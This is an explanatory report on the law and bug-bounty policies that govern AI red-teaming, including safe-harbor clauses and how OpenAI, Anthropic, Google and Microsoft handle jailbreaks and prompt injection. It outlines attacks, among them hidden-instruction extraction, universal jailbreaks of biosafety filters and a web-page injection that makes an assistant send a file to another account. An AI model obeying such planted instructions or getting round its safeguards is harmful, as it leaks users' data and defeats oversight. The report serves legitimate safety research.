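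- Most district courts have held that logging in with valid credentials isn't circumvention, even when the owner hasn't authorized their use. Opening a new account after a ban therefore falls outside section 1201, though the Register added that she wasn't approving it.
- Rate limits, which cap how often a user can send requests, don't require anyone to supply information to gain access. Slowing down to stay within the limit is closer to compliance than to circumvention, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it.
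- Safeguards on a model's output don't lock the model. An almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through, and there was no sign that the system processes a jailbreak prompt differently from any other.

There was also little evidence of harm. Researchers testing jailbreaks had limited their work on Ernie, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu, because of rate limits and suspended accounts, but they hadn't mentioned section 1201. The Register worried that an unnecessary exemption could discourage research by implying that similar work without an exemption was illegal.

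The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, agreed with her about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about hidden instructions. The agency argued that if a lab has trained its model not to reveal them, using a jailbreak to extract them does circumvent a technical measure. The dispute over "areas" under the CFAA is much the same. The agency's argument is stronger to the extent that the instructions are an existing text the lab tried to withhold, though training a model to refuse is a much less reliable barrier than a password.

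Lemley and Henderson add a practical reason why labs might not bring such a claim. To argue that safeguards protect copyrighted works inside a model, a lab might have to admit that the model stores them, and that admission would help publishers who are suing AI companies.

The Library of Congress adopted the final rule, without the exemption, later that month, as IPWatchdog reported in *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The official opinion that researchers probably didn't need an exemption is useful to them, but it doesn't bind a court. It also covers only the conduct described to the Office, mainly jailbreak prompts. The Register noted that breaking an authentication system could well fall under section 1201, and she didn't consider sandbox escapes.

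An existing exemption for good-faith security research covers more conventional testing. It requires either a lawfully acquired device or permission from the computer's owner or operator. Someone examining Claude Code on their own laptop is more likely to meet that condition than someone examining ChatGPT's sandbox, which runs on servers that OpenAI controls.

The next round is under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which faces opposition and will get a fuller review. The security exemption would continue from October 2027 to October 2030. The Office has grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, and supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026. Its overview doesn't list the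 subjects of all ten, so anyone hoping for an AI research exemption would have to check the full notice of 28 October. A new petition would need to show specific research that section 1201 has prevented, which the last one didn't do.

### Breaking the contract

A user who breaks a lab's terms may be in breach of contract even if they haven't violated the CFAA or section 1201. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) argues that leading companies' terms prohibit independent safety research, in effect threatening researchers with bans or legal action. As of December 2024, however, Lemley and Henderson knew of no model maker that had sued to enforce its rules on responsible use, even against clear misuse.

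Lemley and Henderson give several reasons why a lab might hesitate to sue a user for breaking its terms. The lab would have trouble proving how much money an unwanted answer lost it. The user could argue that federal copyright law overrides the term. Labs that train models on material from other people's websites, possibly against those sites' terms, also make unsympathetic plaintiffs. Lemley and Henderson expect rules against harmful uses to survive legal challenges better than rules against competing with the lab. A ban on jailbreaking falls between the two, since it can prevent harm but can also prevent people from finding flaws.

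A lab can still close an account without going to court. The table compares the legal risks of some typical acts. The ratings are an interpretation of the arguments above, because courts have settled few of these points.

| What the user does | Hacking law | Section 1201 | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists files in their own sandbox, where the lab calls this a feature | Very weak case | No obvious lock to bypass | Broad terms might forbid it |
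| Gets the model to reveal hidden instructions | Disputed | Copyright Office doubtful; its adviser thinks it applies | Probably a breach |
| Deliberately opens another customer's files | Strong case | Possible, if they bypassed an access control | Breach |
| Opens a new account after a ban | Serious risk | Probably doesn't apply | Probably a breach |
| Deliberately crashes the service | Strong case | Doesn't apply | Breach |

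### State AI laws

New state laws on AI have done little to change this. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten bills in seven states. Four of the bills had become law by late August, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills regulate large developers and create no new offences for researchers, but none contains a safe harbor for good-faith research. Connecticut's law comes closest to addressing the issue, because it defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization" or beyond what the owner granted, which excludes authorized tests. That definition affects which risks a developer must plan for but doesn't require the developer to permit testing.

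### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is broader than the CFAA in one respect. A person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access they know to be unauthorized, even if they fail. Access is unauthorized if the person lacks consent from someone entitled to control that access. A lab's published permission may therefore matter more in Britain than the strength of its filters. The Act as passed contained no defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at creating one. Researchers in Britain should check whether Parliament has since enacted it.

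Some EU countries protect researchers by statute. Since February 2023, Belgium has allowed people to look for flaws without the owner's consent if they intend no harm and do no more than necessary. They must report promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and need the centre's agreement to publish. Portugal adopted a similar protection in December 2025. It excludes people seeking financial gain beyond their normal pay and bans methods such as phishing and denial-of-service attacks.

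These laws protect researchers more durably than US federal prosecutors' policy does, because a later government would have to change the statute to remove the protection. But legislators wrote them for security vulnerabilities, which clearly include sandbox escapes but may not include prompts that make a model give dangerous advice. The laws also wouldn't prevent a lab from suing under American law.

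The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) deals directly with AI testing. Labs can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to models that pose systemic risks, including versions with fewer safeguards. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, over the evaluators' tests or publications. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service or misuse people's data, and must follow the lab's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

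This goes further than the US arrangements because it covers lawsuits and technical measures such as blocked accounts. But labs set the criteria for who gets access. A user who types "list files /" into ChatGPT from Lisbon or Brussels hasn't applied to be an evaluator, and would have to rely on national law and OpenAI's own rules.

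## What does a safe-harbor clause promise?

A tester's legal risk depends largely on whether the system's owner gave permission and how the owner responds to the testing. Owners can settle both in advance by publishing a safe-harbor clause. A researcher's 2017 dispute with the drone maker DJI showed what can go wrong when a company invites testing without such a clause.

### A bounty without a safe harbor

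DJI, a Chinese maker of consumer drones, announced a bug bounty in August 2017. Kevin Finisterre, a security researcher, began probing its systems and found that its developers had posted private keys in public code on GitHub. Some of the keys opened DJI's cloud storage, where he could read customers' flight logs and see images of their passports and driving licences. Some of the logs came from accounts linked to government and military domains.

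Techdirt's *Drone-Maker DJI Offers Bug Bounty Program, Then Threatens Bug-Finder With The CFAA* (2017) reports that DJI confirmed in writing that its servers were in scope, so Finisterre sent his full report. A DJI employee then told him that the servers were not in scope. On 28 September he received an email from the bounty programme's account saying he had won its top reward, $30,000. After nearly a month of silence, DJI sent him a contract. He said it gave researchers no protection, limited his freedom of speech and put his right to work at risk. Several lawyers disliked it too, and hiring one to renegotiate it would have cost him several thousand dollars. DJI also raised the possibility of CFAA charges. Finisterre gave up the money and published his findings.

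DJI disputed Finisterre's account, calling him a "hacker" who had refused standard bounty terms and threatened the company. SiliconANGLE's *Researcher claims DJI threatened him with legal action* (2017) reported the legal threat as his allegation, and most of the public detail comes from an essay he wrote. But both sides agree that DJI was still negotiating terms with him after he had opened the data. By then he had told DJI exactly what he had done, and had received in return only an email about scope that DJI had since contradicted.

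### How the wording became standard

Before the DJI dispute became public, Amit Elazari, then a doctoral candidate in law at Berkeley, had urged hackers to unite and negotiate better terms. She opened a 2018 talk, *The Law and Economics of Bug Bounties*, with the case. In *Private Ordering Shaping Cybersecurity Policy* (2018), she wrote that bounty contracts invited more than 120,000 hackers to trade flaws legally, but that companies needed to do more to make bounties the safe harbor they claimed to be. Around that time, she could find only four bounties whose terms matched the Justice Department's framework for disclosure programmes, according to The Parallax's *Bug bounties have bugs of their own*.

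Elazari's remedy was standard wording, which she set out to draft in her project *#legalbugbounty*. There she predicted that standard terms would start a "race-to-the-top" among companies. In an article for the bounty platform Bugcrowd, she wrote that around 19 companies had adopted suitable language.

GitHub (2019) later added a full set of safe-harbor terms to its site policy, using templates that one of its lawyers had adapted from an open collection after discussions with researchers. Anyone may reuse those templates. In 2022 HackerOne went further by offering its customers a single short text to adopt, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor. A researcher who has read it once doesn't need a lawyer to interpret each new programme that uses it. HackerOne compares the text to Creative Commons licences, which standardised copyright permissions, and now includes it by default in new programmes.

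pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) counts the Gold Standard in 171 of the 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account, or 29%, although HackerOne describes it as widely adopted. The figure is only a rough guide, because pwnkit makes an automated testing tool and keeps the underlying data private. It is also a poor measure of how many programmes offer no protection at all, because a company can write its own clause, as GitHub did.

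Companies still threaten researchers. *Research Threats*, a public archive, listed 75 confirmed incidents by July 2026. In one incident from May 2026, critics accused Microsoft of threatening a researcher with a possible criminal investigation. The researcher had published unpatched Windows flaws along with code to exploit them, and Microsoft argued that this violated its disclosure process. A safe-harbor clause might not have helped, because such clauses usually protect only people who follow the owner's rules.

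### What each part of a clause does

The most valuable part is a declaration that the research is authorized. Hacking laws such as the CFAA depend on whether access was authorized, so the declaration weakens a central element of the case against a researcher. It can help even against prosecutors and others who haven't promised to leave the researcher alone. GitHub declares research authorized under the CFAA, the DMCA and California's computer-crime statute. HackerOne adds that the declaration may also help the company, because some privacy laws distinguish authorized from unauthorized access, and the company could argue that a researcher's test wasn't a data breach it had to report.

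A promise not to sue removes the risk of a civil claim by the company. GitHub also promises not to notify law enforcement, and a company that adopts HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* agrees not to report the researcher. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a commitment for AI companies that also rules out threats of legal action. A threat can silence someone who can't afford a lawyer, even if the company never intended to go to court.

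A waiver of conflicting terms keeps researchers who follow the bounty rules from breaching their contract with the company. Researchers usually accept a company's terms of service before they read its bounty rules, and those terms may forbid what the bounty rules allow. GitHub waives its conflicting restrictions for the "sole and limited purpose" of research under its bounty, so they still apply to everything else the researcher does.

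Companies can also waive claims under section 1201 of the DMCA, the ban on bypassing technical locks. GitHub and HackerOne limit this waiver to locks on in-scope applications. A company can waive only its own claim, not a prosecution, and Longpre and colleagues point out that deliberate circumvention for financial gain can be a crime. Bounty hunters hope to be paid, so GitHub's statement that the research is authorized under the DMCA is a useful addition to its waiver.

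Safe-harbor clauses offer the least help against third parties. In the Gold Standard, a company promises to "take steps to make known" that the researcher acted in good faith if someone else brings a case. That could be valuable evidence, but it doesn't pay for a defence, and GitHub expressly declines to defend or compensate researchers. GitHub tries to prevent such cases by sharing a report's contents with an affected third party only after that party commits in writing not to sue or go to the police. It also withholds the researcher's identity unless the researcher agrees in writing, though it warns that a court could order disclosure.

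Anthropic promises less here. It keeps researchers' names and contact details private unless the law requires otherwise, but it reserves the right to share the details of a report with third parties "as needed" and doesn't promise to get a commitment from them first.

All these promises depend on good faith and, to some degree, on following the programme's other rules. The Gold Standard defines good-faith research in the same terms as the Justice Department's policy, so it may also exclude people who were only curious when they started. pwnkit searched 590 programme policies for key phrases and classified 131 as banning automated tools. A researcher who sends an AI agent to test a system covered by one of those policies may lose the protection, even with good intentions.

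A company can soften this by forgiving mistakes. GitHub's promise covers "accidental or good faith violations" of its policy. Anthropic and the Gold Standard both call for a good-faith effort to comply, which should also allow honest mistakes.

### The texts side by side

The table compares the safe-harbor clauses in Anthropic's bounty policy of 7 May 2026 and GitHub's terms with HackerOne's two standard texts and the 2024 proposal. The entries for HackerOne's newer text, the AI Research Safe Harbor, are based on the company's own summary.

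| Part | Anthropic | GitHub | HackerOne: Gold Standard | HackerOne: AI Research Safe Harbor | Longpre and colleagues: proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declares research authorized | Not explicitly | Yes, naming the statutes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the CFAA and similar state laws |
| Legal action by the company | Won't pursue any | Won't pursue any or notify law enforcement | Won't bring any or report the researcher | Will refrain | Won't bring or threaten any |
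| Conflicting terms of service | No waiver | Limited waiver | Waived | Limited exemptions | Waived for the research |
| Claims for bypassing technical locks | No separate waiver | Waived for applications in scope | Won't bring them for applications in scope | Summary doesn't mention them | Won't bring them for eligible services |
| If someone else takes legal action | No promise | Will make the researcher's compliance known | Will make the researcher's good faith known | Will support the researcher | Will make the researcher's good faith known |
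| Who judges good faith | Anthropic alone | GitHub alone | Clause doesn't say; guidance says not the company alone | Guidance says not the company alone | Draft doesn't say; paper says not the company alone |

Anthropic's clause includes the fewest protections, but the gaps matter less than they may seem to, because its promise not to pursue "any legal action" is broad enough to cover a contract or DMCA claim that Anthropic itself might bring. It lacks the parts that help against everyone else, chiefly the declaration of authorization and the offer of support.

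Anthropic's policy also contains a circular condition. Researchers must comply with all applicable laws at all times, but whether their access was lawful may depend on whether Anthropic authorized it. Anthropic strongly implies permission by inviting outsiders to test its systems and telling them how to do so. Stating that permission explicitly would remove the circularity.

OpenAI is missing from the table because its disclosure page has no safe-harbor clause. In early 2024, after OpenAI read a draft of a proposal by Longpre and colleagues, it widened its safe harbor to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but thought it was still unclear which activities were protected. This history doesn't reliably show what OpenAI promises researchers now.

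### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

The Gold Standard protects people who look for a "security flaw or vulnerability". A prompt that gets a chatbot to produce dangerous instructions may not reveal either in the traditional sense. HackerOne wrote its AI Research Safe Harbor, announced in January 2026, for this kind of testing. Its guidance lists model behaviour, unintended outputs, safety bypasses and robustness as examples of what researchers may examine. A company can adopt either text or both.

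A company that adopts the AI text promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action and grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms. It also promises to support researchers if third parties make claims over authorized work. These promises cover only AI systems that the company owns or controls. A business that builds a customer-service bot on Claude could presumably authorize tests of its bot, but it couldn't authorize tests of the underlying model on Anthropic's behalf.

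Companies on HackerOne have to select this text, and after that only HackerOne's staff can turn it off. That makes it harder for a company to drop the protection quietly after an embarrassing report. Researchers can check for a badge on the programme's page and read the full text under its safe-harbor tab.

It is hard to tell which AI companies have adopted the safe-harbor text that HackerOne announced. The announcement names no adopters. It lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but that doesn't show that Anthropic has adopted the text. CyberScoop asked Anthropic and OpenAI for comment when the text came out, and neither had replied by publication.

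The fields for both safe harbors are blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy. This doesn't show that Anthropic refused to adopt them, since the same fields are blank in the record of GitHub's bounty rules. However, the record of Anthropic's older disclosure programme marks the Gold Standard as adopted. Anthropic has closed that programme to new reports and sends researchers to the bounty, whose policy contains the clause Anthropic wrote itself. Anyone who relied on the Gold Standard in the old programme should check the bounty's safe-harbor tab before assuming it still applies.

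A badge also doesn't widen what researchers may test. HackerOne says a programme's scope still depends on the assets the company has listed, whichever text it adopts. If a company adopts the AI text but lists only its website and mobile app, it hasn't invited anyone to test its model.

Scope can decide whether the legal promise applies. Bounty rules often leave unclear whether testing an out-of-scope system means losing legal protection or only the reward. GitHub states in its rules that any GitHub domain missing from its list is out of scope, earns no reward and falls outside the safe harbor.

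### A stranger's file

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a company's sandbox keeps customers' files separate. The tester opens two accounts and runs a command in one to try to access a file in the other, but the command returns a stranger's invoice. The tester reads enough to see that it belongs to someone else, stops, deletes the copy and reports the flaw that day.

Anthropic is the easiest party for the tester to deal with. The tester has met its conditions for data reached by accident, so the company shouldn't sue, although it reserves the final judgment.

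A January 2025 version of GitHub's rules requires testers who come across personal information to report it immediately, look no further and delete their copies. GitHub may then ask them to sign a certificate of deletion and a confidentiality agreement. Finisterre also received an agreement after reporting a flaw, but GitHub announces its agreement in advance, limits it to the data the tester accessed and promises that it won't affect the reward. GitHub lists access to another user's data in Actions, its automation service, as a critical flaw, with a reward of $20,000 to $30,000.

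Either the Gold Standard or the proposal by Longpre and colleagues would protect the tester from a company that had adopted it. The AI Research Safe Harbor might not. A leaked invoice is a failure of isolation, which is an ordinary security flaw even when an AI product causes it, so a company that had adopted only this text could argue that it didn't cover the tester's research. Someone who found the invoice while trying a jailbreak would have a stronger claim to protection, but people testing AI products are safest in programmes that have adopted both the Gold Standard and the AI Research Safe Harbor.

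The customer who owns the invoice has made no promise to the tester. If that customer sued, GitHub would confirm that the tester had followed its policy, and a company using the Gold Standard would do much the same. Anthropic does not offer this, so the tester would have to rely on the published policy and a copy of the report. Even a declaration of authorization might not protect the tester, because the customer could argue that the company had no right to let strangers read the invoice. The tester's best defence would be that they read it by accident and stopped.

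A company's promises don't bind prosecutors, so its safe harbor can protect researchers from civil liability but not from criminal liability, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. It can still make a prosecution less likely. GitHub and companies that use the Gold Standard have agreed not to report the tester, and their declarations of authorization would make a charge of unauthorized access harder to prove. Anthropic's policy contains neither provision, so someone testing its systems would rely more on the Justice Department's policy against charging good-faith researchers.

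A safe-harbor clause also doesn't bind the company's suppliers. If the sandbox ran on a rented cloud server and the tester's command reached the cloud provider's own systems, the provider could take action. Both GitHub and HackerOne warn that they can't authorize research on other companies' infrastructure. This warning is hard to follow because a tester usually can't see who owns the machine a command reaches.

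The outcome changes if the tester opens ten more files to measure the leak, because that breaks both companies' rules, even if the tester sincerely believes that a fuller report would help. Anthropic allows only minimal proof, and GitHub tells testers to let its staff assess a leak's scope. Finisterre's case might also have been difficult under these rules. He had seen flight logs and identity documents, and he and DJI could easily have disagreed about how much of that he needed to see to prove that the keys worked.

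### Who judges good faith

When a researcher and a company disagree about a case like that, the protection depends on who decides. Anthropic leaves the decision to its own "sole determination", though it says it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow its guidelines. GitHub's clause is more generous, but GitHub also reserves the right to decide. It says that contacting it before a doubtful test counts heavily in the researcher's favour.

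By contrast, HackerOne recommends that a company and a researcher try to agree on whether the work was in good faith, and turn to accepted standards and best practices if they can't. It also says a company shouldn't withdraw protection because of a later disagreement. If clear evidence of bad faith emerges, HackerOne considers the protection never to have applied.

The guidance also says that protection should cover good-faith research by default and should not depend on terms a researcher accepts when submitting a report. If DJI had worked this way, its late contract could have affected Finisterre's reward but not his legal position.

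All this appears only in HackerOne's guidance, and the Gold Standard clause itself doesn't specify who decides. A researcher could argue that a company that adopted HackerOne's wording also accepted HackerOne's explanation of it, but the company hasn't explicitly promised this. Longpre and colleagues leave a similar gap. They call removing the company's sole discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbor, but their draft commitment doesn't name anyone else to judge good faith.

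Anthropic doesn't explain in its policy why it keeps the decision, but a company has understandable reasons to do so. An attacker who gets caught can claim to be a researcher. Someone might follow every technical rule and then demand money to stay quiet, which is roughly what DJI implied about Finisterre. Longpre and colleagues accept that companies will want to protect their intellectual property and sensitive data, and that the definition of good faith may have to change as AI models create new kinds of harm. A company committed to a fixed definition could find that it has promised not to sue someone for conduct nobody had foreseen.

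They reply that a safe harbor protects conduct, which people can examine afterwards. Those who break the law or the disclosure rules get no protection, whatever they call themselves, and would have to justify their actions in court if the company sued. The company can therefore exclude attackers without judging its own case. Anthropic's clause already bars extortion and threats, so Anthropic doesn't need general discretion to deal with them.

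This answers the worry about impostors fairly well, but the company might still have to argue about good faith before a judge when it wanted to act quickly. Longpre and colleagues concede that the trade-offs need more empirical study. They criticize what the wording allows, and they don't describe Anthropic suing a researcher under it. But even a power the company has never used gives a researcher reason to hesitate before starting a project.

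Anthropic kept the power after the criticism. Its May 2026 policy still contains the phrase "final and sole discretion", which Longpre and colleagues quoted in March 2024. Anthropic is more accommodating about changes to the rules. If it rewrites the policy, flaws that researchers have already disclosed stay under the version in force when they disclosed them. That protects someone who has reported a flaw, but not someone who tested under the old policy and was still writing the report when the policy changed.

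## Does permission to test security cover safety research?

Anthropic's safe harbor covers people who "research and disclose vulnerabilities". A researcher might ask Claude for thousands of job references, changing only the applicant's name, and find that it praises men and women for different things. The finding could matter to many people, but the researcher hasn't broken into anything, and Anthropic excludes model content from the bounty that carries its safe harbor. Other large labs similarly distinguish security flaws, which give someone access or control they shouldn't have, from safety problems, which concern what a model writes or does. This distinction affects whether the lab will pay for a study and, often, whether the researcher has permission to do it.

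### Why labs separated bugs from behaviour

When OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in 2023, researchers had already found jailbreaks that made ChatGPT write malicious code. OpenAI ruled issues with the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" unless they also verifiably affected the security of its services. Its reason, quoted in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, was that safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI asked people to report these through a separate form so that its researchers could use them to improve the model.

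An example from ordinary software shows what OpenAI meant. If a website shows one customer's invoices to another because a programmer forgot an access check, the programmer can add the check and repeat the tester's steps to confirm the fix. Nobody can repair a model that way, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training and no single line contains the fault. A lab can train a model to refuse one jailbreak prompt, but the same request may still work in translation or inside a longer story. A lasting fix may take new training or a separate filter, and either can make the model refuse harmless requests too.

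Bounty programs also need a way to count flaws. Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. If a hundred people each sent in a different wording of a jailbreak, its staff would struggle to decide how many separate flaws had been reported.

This reasoning fits the 2023 rule better than what labs do now. Anthropic and OpenAI both pay for some jailbreaks, but only through programmes that people must apply to join. They mostly want universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions or topics. A universal jailbreak is more like a conventional bug than a single bad answer is, because it shows that a whole safeguard has failed, and a lab can rebuild a safeguard.

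### What OpenAI's safety programme accepts

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026 covers some of what the 2023 rule excluded. It pays up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems for which researchers suggest clear remedies, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI pays far more for security flaws. In November it more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical security findings, and Pogorelec reports no matching rise for safety.

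The first category covers agents, which are products that act for a user, such as OpenAI's browser and its coding tool Codex. OpenAI wants reports of attacks in which an attacker's text hijacks someone's agent and makes it leak data or do harm. These attacks must succeed at least 50% of the time, but the announcement doesn't specify how many attempts a researcher should make to show this. With few attempts, a less reliable attack can meet the requirement by luck. An attack that works 40% of the time has about a one in four chance of succeeding in at least 10 of 20 attempts.

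A reliability threshold is a poor measure of danger. If an attack works 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who sends seven malicious emails has a better than even chance of hijacking the assistant that reads them. But it is hard to confirm that an unreliable attack has been fixed. If a repair did nothing, engineers who tried that 10% attack 20 times would still see no successes about one time in eight. OpenAI seems to have chosen a threshold that suits its engineers, even though it excludes some attacks that would work well enough for a criminal.

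OpenAI also accepts reports of its agents taking forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, and of other harmful actions if the researcher can show "plausible and material harm". Tests that involve MCP must follow third parties' terms, so a researcher who wants to hijack an agent through a connected mail service also needs to read the mail provider's terms. If those terms forbid security testing, OpenAI's permission covers only the part of the experiment that runs on its own systems.

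The second category is proprietary information, including model outputs that reveal information about the model's reasoning, a subject over which OpenAI warned some users in 2024. The third is the integrity of accounts and the platform. Examples include bypassing controls on automated use, manipulating the signals OpenAI uses to decide whether to trust an account, and evading a suspension or ban. The obvious way to demonstrate the last of these is to evade a ban, which is among the legally riskiest things an account holder can do. OpenAI invites such reports in its announcement but doesn't explain how to produce the evidence safely.

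Jailbreaks remain out of scope, but the wording is somewhat ambiguous. One sentence excludes them outright, while another excludes general bypasses of the content rules that lack a "demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as those that produce rude language or easily searchable facts. The second sentence might suggest that a bypass with a serious impact could qualify. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The objection from 2023 is now a requirement, so a researcher reporting a safety flaw has to show that OpenAI could fix it like a bug.

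OpenAI runs private campaigns for certain dangerous subjects. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened for applications in April, offered $25,000 to the first tester to find one prompt that would get the model to answer five biological safety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI (2026) later raised the reward to $50,000, added GPT-5.6, and announced that only GPT-5.6 would be in scope after 27 July. OpenAI invites testers it already trusts and reviews applications from others.

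### Anthropic's mailbox and private programme

Anthropic limits its public bounty to "infrastructure and code" and takes reports of jailbreaks and other safety problems by email. Its policy doesn't mention a reward for these safety reports. Anthropic promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but makes no such promise for safety reports.

The paid programme for model safety requires an application. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks against a safety system it hadn't yet released. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for defeating an updated version of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that follow a written list of what Claude may and may not discuss. Anthropic (2025) wanted jailbreaks that would help someone misuse Claude on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear subjects. It asked for experienced red teamers (people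 who test systems by attacking them) or others who had shown they could find jailbreaks. When the round ended, Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4, which also required an application.

When it announced that round, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as "a vulnerability" that consistently gets past Claude's safety measures. That wording gives uninvited researchers only a weak argument that Anthropic's safe harbor for vulnerability research covers looking for one. The safe harbor requires people to follow the bounty policy, which puts jailbreaks out of scope, and the *Usage Policy* requires prior authorization for jailbreaking.

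### Google and Microsoft

Google added AI to its existing bounty programme for product abuse in 2023. It excluded harmful uses of its AI that other tools already made possible, such as answering a dangerous question whose answer was already online (Google, 2023). In October 2025 it moved AI issues to a separate bounty programme. *How we're securing the AI frontier*, by two Google executives (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025), says people should report concerns about content through the feedback function inside each product. This records details such as the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and plan "model-wide safety training".

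Google's new AI bounty covers attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information, steal a model's parameters or persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. But OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* says Google's examples of qualifying bugs include two prompt injections. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other summarizes someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. Google probably pays based on the harm rather than the technique, so an injection that only makes Gemini write something odd would earn nothing. The highest base reward is $20,000, and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* puts the maximum for outstanding reports at $30,000.

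Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays $250 to $30,000 for flaws in its consumer assistant, and may pay more. It normally doesn't pay for prompt injections that affect only the attacker, attempts to leak the assistant's hidden instructions, or cases where the model only simulates running code. Microsoft's bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot has the same rule about prompt injections.

Microsoft's staff use a separate classification to sort AI reports. Microsoft rates an injection that steals another user's data or acts with that user's privileges as critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and important if the victim has to click. Content problems, whose categories include CBRN weapons, self-harm, election misinformation and fairness, get no severity rating. Microsoft decides whether each is in scope for investigation, considering how detailed the answer was and whether the information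 was available elsewhere. Researchers can report most content problems through the same portal as security flaws by selecting "AI derived harm", though they shouldn't normally expect a reward.

### Four studies that need a home

The table shows where a researcher would take each of four plausible studies of deployed products. Some entries are interpretations, because few of the rules mention these studies by name.

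| Study | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in ordinary answers | No category; perhaps case by case | Email; no reward mentioned | Product feedback; outside the bounty | Portal, under fairness; normally unpaid |
| Jailbreak of a biological-weapons safeguard | Private bounty; up to $50,000 | Private bounty, as of May 2025 | Product feedback; outside the bounty | Portal, under CBRN; normally unpaid |
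| Prompt injection against the researcher's own agent | Safety bounty; up to $7,500 | Probably the security bounty | AI bounty, if it causes a listed harm | Copilot bounty, if it threatens other users |
| Extraction of hidden instructions | Perhaps the safety bounty | Unclear; perhaps email | Not among the harms reported as in scope | Not a vulnerability; normally unpaid |

The bias study (the job-reference experiment) involves no trickery, so the researcher may not need special permission to ask the questions. But it needs thousands of automated requests, which a lab's terms may restrict. OpenAI also forbids "unsolicited safety testing" without defining it. Microsoft welcomes reports about unfair treatment, which comes close to inviting the research, but doesn't expressly authorize the testing. HackerOne's AI Research Safe Harbor would fit the study well at any company that had adopted it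 and listed its model as a target.

Google's feedback function suits this study badly because it captures the context of a single answer. Each reference letter in the experiment might look fine by itself, and the bias appears only when the letters are compared. OpenAI's case-by-case route has a similar limitation, since a small difference spread over thousands of letters has no "discrete" remedy. Of the four companies, only Microsoft has a named category for this kind of bias, even though it affects many users.

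The jailbreak study offers the largest rewards to researchers whom a lab accepts. They also have the clearest permission, because the lab has asked them to attack a particular safeguard. Anthropic's mailbox is for people who come across jailbreaks, not for those who set out to build them. Since May 2025 the company has also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media or public forums that draw out information about biological threats. Someone who finds such a jailbreak online therefore has a clearer invitation to report it than its creator had to build it.

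It can also be unclear where to report a jailbreak when one company's product uses another's model. Microsoft tells Copilot testers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's model directly to OpenAI. But if a tester gets Copilot to explain something dangerous and suspects the model is at fault, OpenAI's public programme excludes the finding as a jailbreak. Its private programme is for universal jailbreaks of a named OpenAI model and is open only to approved testers. Microsoft would probably still take the report as a content problem, but the tester can't easily tell whether the model or Microsoft's own software was at fault.

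For the agent study, the researcher opens two accounts, plants instructions in a web page and has an assistant on the first account summarize the page. The instructions make the assistant send a harmless test file to the second account. This study fits the bounties best because OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have all invited reports of attacks like this, and a researcher who uses only their own data avoids most of the danger to others. Microsoft also places its bounty under a legal safe harbor and asks testers to use a personal account with "MSOBB" in its name where possible.

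Microsoft excludes injections that affect only the attacker. Because this researcher owns both accounts, they could wrongly conclude that the exclusion applies to them. The rule is presumably about people who type hostile instructions into their own chat and get a strange answer, whereas an attack that arrives through a web page could work on anyone who reads the page. To be safe, the report should explain how the attack could harm a stranger.

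Anthropic's position is less clear. The company eventually accepted Rehberger's report of a similar data theft as a security flaw, so it will probably accept this one. But the exemption for bounty research in its *Usage Policy* doesn't apply to the ban on unauthorized prompt injection. Anyone planning the study would be wise to first write to the bounty's contact address, which takes questions about whether research fits Anthropic's guidelines.

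GitHub judges reports about its Copilot agent by where the agent can act. It lists prompt injection, including text hidden in files and comments, among ineligible submissions. It wants reports that show the agent reaching beyond its assigned repository or its changes being merged without the required review. A report about a planted comment could therefore become eligible if the researcher shows that the comment makes the agent do either of these things.

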